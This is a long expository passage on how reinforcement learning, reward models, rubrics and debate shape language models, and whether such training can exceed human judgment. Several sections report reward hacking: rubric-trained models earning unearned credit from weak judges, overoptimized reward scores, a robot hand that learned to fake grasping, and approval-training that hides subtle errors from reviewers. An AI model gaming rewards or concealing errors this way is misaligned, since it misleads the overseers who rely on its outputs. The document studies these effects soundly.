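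AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months before defeating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialized chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. It found standard corner sequences that human professionals use, and later preferred variations that had been unknown. It learned ladders, capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, late in its training.

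In the comparison most relevant to step 1, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to predict the moves of expert human players. It became better at this than any earlier program they compared it with, and it was stronger at first than the network that learned from self-play. It was also better at forecasting who would win professional games. But the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training, despite predicting human moves less accurately. When the strongest move differs from the usual human one, a player has to predict human moves less accurately to play better.

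A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but it had also learned from human games and relied on features designed by people. The human games, the features, or both may have held Master back, but the match doesn't show which.

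AlphaGo Zero's strength came partly from searching ahead during play. The full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network, playing its preferred move without any search, reached 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The search needs an exact simulation of what happens after each move. Go's rules provide one, so they help the program during play as well as training.

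### Verifiable rewards in language models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero applied the same idea to language models, with two large differences. It started from a pretrained model rather than random weights, and it did not search through exact future positions. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), other reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Kimi 1.5, also relied on large-scale reinforcement learning of this kind.

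A much smaller experiment allows a comparison like the one in Go. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues started from a pretrained model with 4 billion weights. They trained one copy to imitate 5,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Another copy attempted 5,000 competition problems and got a reward of 1 for each correct final answer. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved on four mathematics benchmarks.

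| Benchmark | Starting model | After imitation | After outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 79.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 | 29.3 | 41.3 |
| Minerva | 35.7 | 29.0 | 47.8 |
| AIME | 7.7 | 14.8 | 14.3 |

Outcome rewards helped on all four benchmarks. Imitation made the model worse on three of them, but on AIME, a hard American math competition, it did slightly better than outcome rewards. Besides the training signal, the runs differed in how many times they went through their examples, three for imitation and fifteen for reinforcement learning. The gain from outcome rewards on MATH500 came mostly from better reasoning. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of attempts, while correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer fell from 1.8% to 0.6%.

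By late 2026, math benchmarks such as MATH500 were nearly too easy for small public models. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, studied models trained to reason at length before answering. The starting models, some with only 1.5 billion weights, got 85% to 91% of MATH500 right when they finished reasoning within 16,000 tokens. Yang had to add 276 recent contest problems for a harder test. Models also improved quickly at coding, though faulty test suites make their scores hard to interpret.

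It is unclear how much of this is due to reinforcement learning, because the laboratories don't publish how they trained their strongest models. A new model may differ from the previous one in its pretraining data, its size, the demonstrations it learned from, the tools it can use and the time it spends on each question. The case for reinforcement learning therefore rests partly on open experiments, where researchers change the training and keep the rest fixed. Those experiments use much smaller models and much less computing power, so a limit found in them might not apply to the laboratories' own training.

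Companies have also claimed that their models proved new mathematical results, but independent mathematicians have not checked many of these proofs. An unchecked proof is weak evidence that a model has surpassed its human teachers.

### Whether the training adds ability

A better score after training could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves more often the problems it could already solve sometimes. To separate the two, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *q*, then

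pass@k = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts before training, and after training solves one in 90% of its attempts and the other in none. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the starting model almost certainly solves both (it has a 99.4% chance on each), while the trained model solves only one.

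Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, code and problems with images. The models they trained or collected had roughly 7 to 32 billion weights, and for mathematics they started from plain pretrained models. The trained models did better on a single attempt, sometimes by nearly 30 points, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-weight starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one run they followed, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling.

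A model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the working by hand for the hardest problems that the models solved. On one set, the starting model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Correct code is harder to guess, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the starting model, and found that they looked like the starting model's own more typical answers. That check covered only two problems, so it adds little evidence.

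By contrast, a model trained by distillation, in which it learns from reasoning written by a stronger model, stayed clearly above its starting model over the whole range of *k*. This evidence suggests that imitating a better teacher extended what a model could solve, while practice with a verifier only made it more reliable. Yue and colleagues, whose paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, called for better exploration and larger runs, and left open whether scaling up could eventually take a model past its starting point.

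One reply is that their training was too short. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project, reported that much longer training does expand the set of problems a model can solve. Yang, an independent researcher, later compared 20 released models, including ProRL v2, with the models they had started from. The study divides each gain into three parts. Finishing means answering before the token limit runs out, reliability means being right more often once finished, and reach means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Yang corrects reach for luck by subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved.

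At tight limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing the answer accounted for 82% of the change. So some of the gain measured on benchmarks comes from models learning to fit their answers within the token limit. On the problems where training helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44, but the starting models scored 0.80 when given 64,000 tokens. Where the starting model usually finished anyway, the gain was in reliability, which rose on physics problems in all sixteen such cases.

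Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of problems. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and found that 3.5% of them, about five problems, remained in that group after more attempts and closer reading. In another check, language models compared right and wrong answers to the same problem and picked out the step that made the difference. That step appeared in the starting model's other attempts in all 26 cases, so the starting model could already produce the step but often failed to complete the solution.

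ProRL v2 looks a little better than most models in this study, but the difference is too small to be conclusive. On physics at its own limit of 8,000 tokens, all of its gain came from finishing its answers within the limit. On three problems it succeeded in at least half of its attempts while its starting model failed every time, and the reverse never happened. ProRL v2's reach rises to 6.7 points if Yang also counts as unsolved the problems where the starting model was never right but sometimes ran out of tokens. Across the models, the number of training steps barely correlated with reach (0.13). This is only weak evidence against the idea that longer training helps, because the models also differ in their data and training methods.

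All 20 of Yang's models started from models that already reasoned at length, which may leave less for reinforcement learning to add. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares training from two starting points on a set of school-level word problems. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reinforcement learning mainly sharpened what the model already did. When applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Yin and colleagues likewise found that their trained models beat the starting model at every number of attempts up to 32, on problems from three years of AIME. These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Yue and colleagues, who often saw the starting model take the lead only at higher numbers of attempts, which a test that stops at 32 can't rule out.

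Small studies can also understate how much new ability the training adds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 word problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but they were never far out of its reach, since it succeeded on about 23.5% of single attempts. In the same study, training for 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408. The paper concludes that short training mostly brings out ability the model already has, while long training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

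If a model never solves a problem by chance, a teacher can help it find a first success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) samples many attempts to find problems at the edge of what a model can solve, then gives the model a small amount of a teacher's guidance on some of them. Some attempts then succeed, so the advantages are no longer all zero and reinforcement learning can strengthen the new way of reasoning. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training with verifiable rewards. Because the teacher supplied the new pattern, the result fits the finding that models gain new reasoning from outside and reliability from practice. Yang tried something similar in physics, giving an 8-billion-weight model the physical setup of problems it almost never solved. This did not clearly help on new problems, and the reward raised the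 success rate on a problem only after the model had produced a correct solution to it.

Yue and colleagues also suggested that models might discover more if they could act over several turns and see the results. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests this with models that use tools. On questions that compare two things, reinforcement learning made five problems solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve one. Training on expert examples did about as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. On mathematics problems, which the training had left out, the model gained three and lost three.

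Pass@k is informative only at numbers of attempts that somebody could actually run. Yue and colleagues, who used 128 to 1,024, point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats a large-*k* pass rate as one practical measure of which full solutions are within a model's range, without equating the two. A model might be able to produce every step of a proof and still not put the steps together in a thousand attempts, in which case pass@k would count the proof as beyond the model.

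### What each answer does to the argument

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ability reliable, then verifiers mainly draw out what pretraining taught, as Guo and colleagues suggested. According to step 6, superhuman judgment on uncheckable questions must come from pretraining. That would be less surprising if superhuman judgment on checkable questions largely came from pretraining too. Step 1 would still hold in a narrower form, in which a model surpasses its teachers by doing every time what they do only occasionally, such as playing move B, which one human player in ten already chose.

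If reinforcement learning adds ability rather than only eliciting what a model already has, checkable and uncheckable domains differ more, and the prospects for fields such as strategy or ethics are worse. Training with a verifier would then be a source of new skill that those fields lack, and better elicitation could not replace it.

The open experiments support the first answer for models of this size, with small exceptions. I would not extend that answer to outcome rewards in general, because AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample.

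The untrained Go network gave some probability to every legal move, so with unlimited attempts it could have produced its best later games before any training. But with roughly 250 legal moves at each of 150 turns, random play would produce any particular game about once in 10^360 tries. Training reached such games through millions of small updates, each of which made slightly better play common enough for the next improvement to turn up in the samples. Nothing in the policy gradient prevents a language model from extending its abilities in the same way. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, however, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell as training went on.

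Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task is long. Suppose a project takes 200 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 7 projects in ten billion. At 99% per step, it will finish about 13% of them. The first model could do each individual step, but sampling from it would almost never produce a finished project. Tests on problems that take a few pages of working would miss most of this effect.

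A model that is right once in 256 attempts is less useful in practice than one that is right the first time, but where a verifier exists, a developer can run all 256 attempts and keep the one that passes, with no further training. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models' success rate on a single attempt was still more than 40 percentage points below the share of problems their starting models could solve in 256 attempts, so even in mathematics there was much more ability to draw out. On a question of strategy or ethics, the 256 answers might include one that is better than any expert's, but the developer would have no verifier to pick it out.

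## Training with a substitute for a verifier

Without a verifier, a developer who wants the best of 256 answers has to rely on human judgment or a model that predicts it. Step 4 of the argument is that training on these substitutes stops improving the developer's model near the limit of human judgment. In many experiments, improvement stopped well before that limit because the predictive model matched the judges' opinions poorly.

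### How a reward model works

A developer starts with a model that can already answer prompts, usually after some training on demonstrations. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons, the developer takes another language model and changes its output from token probabilities to a single number, the score *r*. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

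P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability this formula gives to the choices people made.

The trained reward model can score answers that no person has read. The developer can have the language model write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score, which researchers call best-of-*n*. The developer can also use the score in the policy gradient in place of a verifier's 1 or 0. Developers usually add a penalty for moving the model too far from its starting point, and some collect new comparisons once the model's answers have changed.

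Suppose the reward in the three-move game came from human judges comparing the moves, instead of from the results of played games. The judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and A to C 90% of the time. If the reward model gives A a score of 0, the formula puts B at about −0.85 and C at about −2.20. A model that imitates human play has an average score of −0.52, so the first update makes A more likely and both B and C less likely. When the reward came from game results, the first update made B more likely.

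By the end of training, the model plays A almost every time and wins 50% of its games. This is better than the 48.5% it won by imitating people, because the judges are right about C. It could win 55% with B, but the judges prefer A, and another ten thousand comparisons would only measure that preference more precisely.

A penalty for straying from the starting model changes the result slightly. With a fairly weak penalty, the win rate reaches about 50.1%, because the model has nearly stopped playing C but still plays B about 3% of the time. If the developer weakens the penalty further, the model stops playing B and the win rate falls back to 50%, even though the reward model's score is still rising. This is a small case of overoptimization, which means raising an imperfect score so far that the quality it is meant to measure starts to fall.

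### The overoptimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Human comparisons are expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its score as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained much smaller reward models on those labels, then tracked the gold score while optimizing a language model against the small ones.

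Their measure of how far the language model had moved is *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become since the start. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the small reward model's errors pull it down. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

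| Distance *d* | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 6 | 7.4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.89 |

Quality peaks at a distance of about 2.7, where the model's typical answers are already some 1,600 times more probable than at the start. It falls back to the starting model's level at about 7.4 and keeps getting worse after that. The small reward model's score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would miss the decline.

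Larger reward models had a smaller β. At β = 0.4, the peak in this example moves to about 4.5 and rises from 1.36 to 1.79. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model did not make the overoptimization worse. The penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping the training early and did not raise the peak.

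Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to ordinary noise, because some of the highest-scoring answers scored well by luck. Under simple assumptions, noise makes the real gain smaller than the apparent one but never turns it into a loss. They attribute the eventual fall mainly to answers unlike any in the comparisons the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the pairs that the judges saw, the reward model may learn that longer is better, and training will then produce answers that are far too long.

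The curve has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Their answer is that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

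√(min{log *M*, *K*})

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit set by the data by only about 41%. They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted far better than growth in proportion to *M* or to its square root, although for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

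In each of these experiments, a model acts as the judge and its verdict counts as the truth. The experiments therefore measure how far a reward model departs from its judge but not how far the judge departs from the truth, so they don't test step 4 directly. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

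### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one impression of overall quality with a list of criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, guided by a reference answer. Another model then judged each attempt against the rubric for that question. In the simplest version, the judge decided whether the attempt met each criterion, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

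One question asks how much bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting acidosis too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, including applying the formula, recommending about 150 and explaining why the first dose is only partial. With the team's weights, an answer that reports the patient's data and does the arithmetic correctly, but recommends the full 780, would earn about a third of the points.

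In one experiment, the team trained copies of a model with 7 billion weights on different signals, then tested them on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which a model scores answers against criteria written by physicians.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with the reference answer in view | 31.7% |
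| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with any of the rubrics beat training with plain marks, and every reward-based method beat imitation. But access to an expert-style answer improved results by almost 8 points for plain marks and about 4 points for model-written rubrics. Much of the useful information therefore came from the reference answers. The test also can't reveal superhuman answers, because it gives no credit for strengths the physicians didn't list.

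Rubrics are also vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and another with a much stronger judge. A panel of three leading models checked the results. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly counted as satisfied, and by the end it rejected 65%. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

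In about a third of the 53,447 cases of unearned credit, the criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In others, the judge credited a claim that the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea as the same one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

Even with the stronger judge, training made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The panel's models preferred the trained model's answers when they had the rubric, but the starting model's answers when they did not. Most of the rubric's criteria reward an answer for including something, and few penalize it for adding a false claim. These judges are all models, though the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

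Several projects try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which worked mainly on short fiction, adds one criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight, so the reward changes before the model has learned to exploit it. The judge compares pairs of stories instead of scoring each one. Ordinary rubric training plateaued within a few hundred steps, while this method kept improving past 1,000, and human readers preferred its stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, which has only 4 billion parameters, so the gains required neither a stronger judge nor new human opinions.

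Rubrics can also complement a verifier. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which training with verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubric rewards for open ones gave better results than training with either kind of reward alone.

### Turning an open question into multiple choice

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, used a real verifier on open-ended tasks. They took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference data, each with one preferred and one rejected answer, and put the two answers in random order. The model had to reason about which was better and reply A or B, and a simple program checked the letter.

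A 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length averaged 40.76 across seven benchmarks after this training, compared with 37.47 after ordinary training against a reward model. Almost half of that difference came from AlpacaEval alone. A model without built-in reasoning gained only half a point. Training on multiple choice alone made the models give very short answers, so the team mixed in a small amount of reward-model training to prevent this.

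The program that checks the letter makes no mistakes, but the answer key records somebody's preferences. If the people or models that labelled the data shared a bias, the key contains it, and the program reliably rewards the model for reproducing it. For the three-move game, the key would list A as the correct answer in 70% of the questions that pit A against B. Recasting preferences this way removes the reward model's errors in copying the judge, but not the judge's own errors.

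### Models that check their own proofs

Mathematics written in ordinary prose has no automatic verifier. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to check proofs instead. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The model critiqued and scored each proof, and earned more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

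A checker could still predict a low score correctly while inventing errors to justify it. The team therefore trained another model to review the critiques and judge whether the errors were real. The average quality score that this model gave the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own assessment × quality of its critique)

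When the checker scores a proof 0, the model that wrote it gets no reward if it rated the proof perfect, and 0.24 if it reported the flaw and described it well. A correct proof that the model also rates as correct gets the full reward of 1. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws in them.

As the proofs improved, experts needed more time to find the remaining errors. In the last two rounds of training, the team replaced human labels with automatic ones. They ran the checker many times on each proof and labelled it flawed if enough critiques agreed on a low score and the reviewing model confirmed those critiques. If no confirmed flaw turned up, they labelled the proof correct.

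Mathematicians graded the final results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The comparison favours the model, which started with 64 proofs per problem, ran 64 checks on each and could refine them for up to 16 rounds, while students work alone under a time limit. Still, training on a signal that began as human opinion produced a model that beat the best human score on the Putnam.

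Experts could grade every one of these proofs, so this performance is superhuman only in a sense that people could recognise. Mathematical errors are also unusually easy to confirm once somebody points them out, so a critique can work much like a certificate. The method would be weaker for moral verdicts, because people may still disagree about whether what a critic points to is a flaw.

Repeated checks by one model also provide less assurance than they seem to. If each check had an independent 20% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that the flaw survived 64 checks would be less than one in a million. But checks by the same model are not independent, and a flaw that the model cannot detect will survive all 64.

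### Debate and decomposition

Some proposals would strengthen the human judge instead. The simplest are to choose and train judges carefully, or to have experts revise their views over several structured rounds. Bowkis and colleagues expect these to be insufficient because human judgment has limits that better procedures don't remove. More ambitious proposals would break a hard judgment into parts that people can check. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and each tries to expose the weakest point in the other's case.

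Suppose one system argues that a company should open shops in India and supports this with estimates of demand, costs and likely competition. A second system replies that the cost estimate leaves out import duties. The human judge then only has to check whether the estimate includes the duties, rather than evaluate the whole plan. If each debater can find the other's errors, a false case should lose at whichever step is false. Decomposition also has people judge small questions, but without an opponent, and a fixed procedure combines their answers.

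In their May 2026 paper, which Irving co-wrote, Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections. They are writing about using AI agents to research whether the next AI system is safe, but the objections apply to many hard judgments. One is that some of the small questions still require judgment. For example, somebody has to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model shows about a different, more advanced one. Experts may disagree about that, and a mistake can invalidate everything that depends on it. Decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues leave open whether that is true of the tasks that matter most.

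The other objection is that the uncertainties are correlated. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model has no hidden goals, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes were independent, all ten would be wrong together about once in ten million cases. But if there is a 5% chance that they all rely on the same false assumption, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. The AI agents that wrote the papers and the people reviewing them can share assumptions without noticing. Debate was designed for arguments whose conclusion follows if every step holds, and it has no good rule for combining probabilities that depend on each other in unknown ways.

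The objection to debate is least serious when an argument is close to a proof, and most serious for questions such as whether to enter a market, where the estimates of demand, price and cost may all assume the same rate of economic growth.

### Whether human judgment is a ceiling

People can often recognise better work than they can produce, which is the main reason to doubt that training on their judgments is limited to their own level. Motwani and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They had a model write several stories, compare them in pairs and pick a winner. The winners beat the model's single attempts more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. This evidence comes from models judging stories, and another model decided whether the winners were better.

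If the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 answers is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge gets all of that improvement by picking the best answer, even if it couldn't write any of the answers itself. A judge whose random errors are as large as the real differences in quality still gets about 1.8 standard deviations. Training can then make such answers typical, and selection can start again from there. Random errors therefore slow progress but don't limit how far it can go.

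Pooling several judges reduces random errors further. If each judge picks the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of eleven picks it about 92% of the time. But in the three-move game each judge is right about A and B only 30% of the time, and a majority of eleven such judges does worse, at about 8%.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and the same description fits human judges. On this description, pooling scores removes only the noise, and training makes outputs that the bias favours more likely.

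The main argument for a ceiling is that training against a judge changes which errors remain. Bowkis and colleagues write that optimizing for approval concentrates mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, 90 have an obvious mistake and 10 have a subtle one, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious mistakes but only 10% of the subtle ones. The reviewer approves the 900 good answers, along with 9 that have obvious mistakes and 9 that have subtle ones. If the trained model produces answers in those proportions and the reviewer checks them again, about 90% of the mistakes that get through will be subtle.

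In this example, however, the share of wrong answers falls from 10% to about 1%. Training for approval has made the model much better, but the reviewer can now find almost none of the mistakes that remain. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the subtle mistakes could do. It would probably be fine for a cooking assistant, but when judging whether an AI system is safe to release, one subtle mistake could matter more than all the obvious ones.

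The result is worse if reviewers prefer the mistake. If they like a confident wrong answer more than a hedged correct one, as the judges in the game like A more than B, training increases the share of wrong answers, and a more capable model finds such answers faster.

So step 4 holds for errors that judges share but is too pessimistic about errors they don't. On many questions, a model could do much better than its judges before their shared errors stopped it from improving. In practice, developers often run into defects in the reward model or rubric first, so better substitutes may still yield large gains.

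Testing the ceiling would require questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judges don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a source of such questions: tasks that experts can grade reliably and non-experts can't. They propose these tasks for testing methods such as debate, but the tasks could also test step 4. An experimenter could train a model on the non-experts' approval alone, then have the experts grade the model's answers to see whether it avoided the mistakes that the non-experts share.

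## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over

A developer who distrusts human judges can train a model only on tasks that a program can score and hope that the skill carries over to other tasks. Banks similarly hire physicists partly because they expect careful reasoning to carry over to finance. Step 5 of the argument is that the skill won't carry over far enough to produce superhuman judgment on tasks that a program can't score, so we need to know how much skill carries over, and what kind.

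### Separating the prompts from the reward

A model trained on mathematics with a verifier differs from a chatbot trained with a reward model in both its training prompts and the kind of reward it receives. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. In their main experiment, every reinforcement learning run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same optimizer, the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the weights.

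The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly science and engineering, with some business, economics and history), or open-ended chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a school science project. The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model, which scored the whole reply without seeing a correct answer. For the web questions, the verifier was a small model that compared the final answer with the known answer.

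| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

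The chat score is the percentage of 805 requests on which another language model, used as a judge, prefers the tested model's reply to one from GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The percentage is adjusted for reply length.

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to mathematics scores. The model trained on chat prompts, only 4.4% of which were about mathematics or statistics, did almost as well on MATH500 as the one trained on competition problems with a verifier. Every run also improved at coding by about 20 points or more, although the mathematics and web prompts contained almost no programming. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may itself pick up signs of correct reasoning. The pretrained model may also have already had much of this ability, which almost any sensible training brought out. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gain,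 raising the MATH500 score to 76.4.

In chat, by contrast, training on mathematics with a verifier raised the score from 4.3 to 29.9, even though the model had not trained on conversation or human preferences. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 61.2. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3.

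Switching from the verifier to the reward model added 4.4 points on mathematics prompts and 12.7 on web questions. A reply to a business question can be better or worse in many ways besides its final answer, so a model can learn more from a reward that scores the whole reply. Outcome rewards also transferred much better than imitation. A copy of the model trained to imitate worked mathematics solutions scored only 5.2 on chat.

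Training on checkable tasks can also undo some of what a model has learned from open ones. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained model further on mathematics with the verifier, its chat score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. When they trained on mathematics first and chat second, the model scored 83.2 on MATH500, the highest of their 4-billion-weight runs, but only 48.8 on chat.

### How much of the gain is transfer

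One way to express transfer as a number is to compare the gain from practising elsewhere with the gain from practising the target task:

share carried over = (gain on chat from mathematics with a verifier) / (gain on chat from chat with a reward model)

For the 4-billion-weight model this is (29.9 − 4.3) / (61.2 − 4.3), or about 45%. Yin and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other models.

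| Starting model | Chat score before | After mathematics with a verifier | After chat with a reward model | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |

The Llama model's developer had already trained it to follow instructions, while the Qwen models had only learned to continue text and often failed to stop. Before mathematics training, 25.6% of the 4-billion-weight model's replies on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, ran on until they hit the length limit. After it, only 3.2% did. So much of the transfer in the Qwen models was probably the habit of giving a finished answer to a question, which mathematics practice teaches as well as conversation does. The Llama model already had this habit and gained very little at chat from mathematics. The comparison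 isn't clean, though, because the Llama model also learned less mathematics from the same training (43.6 to 46.8 on MATH500) and so had less to carry over.

These experiments are also far from the case in step 5. The models are small, answered in a single turn, and did not use the long reasoning that current systems rely on. The chat scores depend heavily on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the score for mathematics with a verifier fell from 29.9 to 8.9 and the score for chat with the reward model fell from 61.2 to 21.9, although the order stayed the same. The benchmark also favours the reward model to some extent, because both approximate what people like in a reply.

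A judge may prefer a model's reply to GPT-4 Turbo's only because it is clearer or friendlier, so the preference is not a sign of superhuman judgment. The experiments show that practice on checkable tasks makes a raw model a better conversational assistant, and that direct practice with a decent substitute for a verifier improves it much more. We can't tell from either result whether mathematics practice would improve a model's advice on entering a market.

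### Other domains, larger models and longer tasks

Most research on transfer measures it between checkable domains, because these are easy to score. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on one type of puzzle at a time and found more transfer than expected. Practice on algorithmic puzzles improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%. Practice on games helped with algebra even though the model remained poor at the games.

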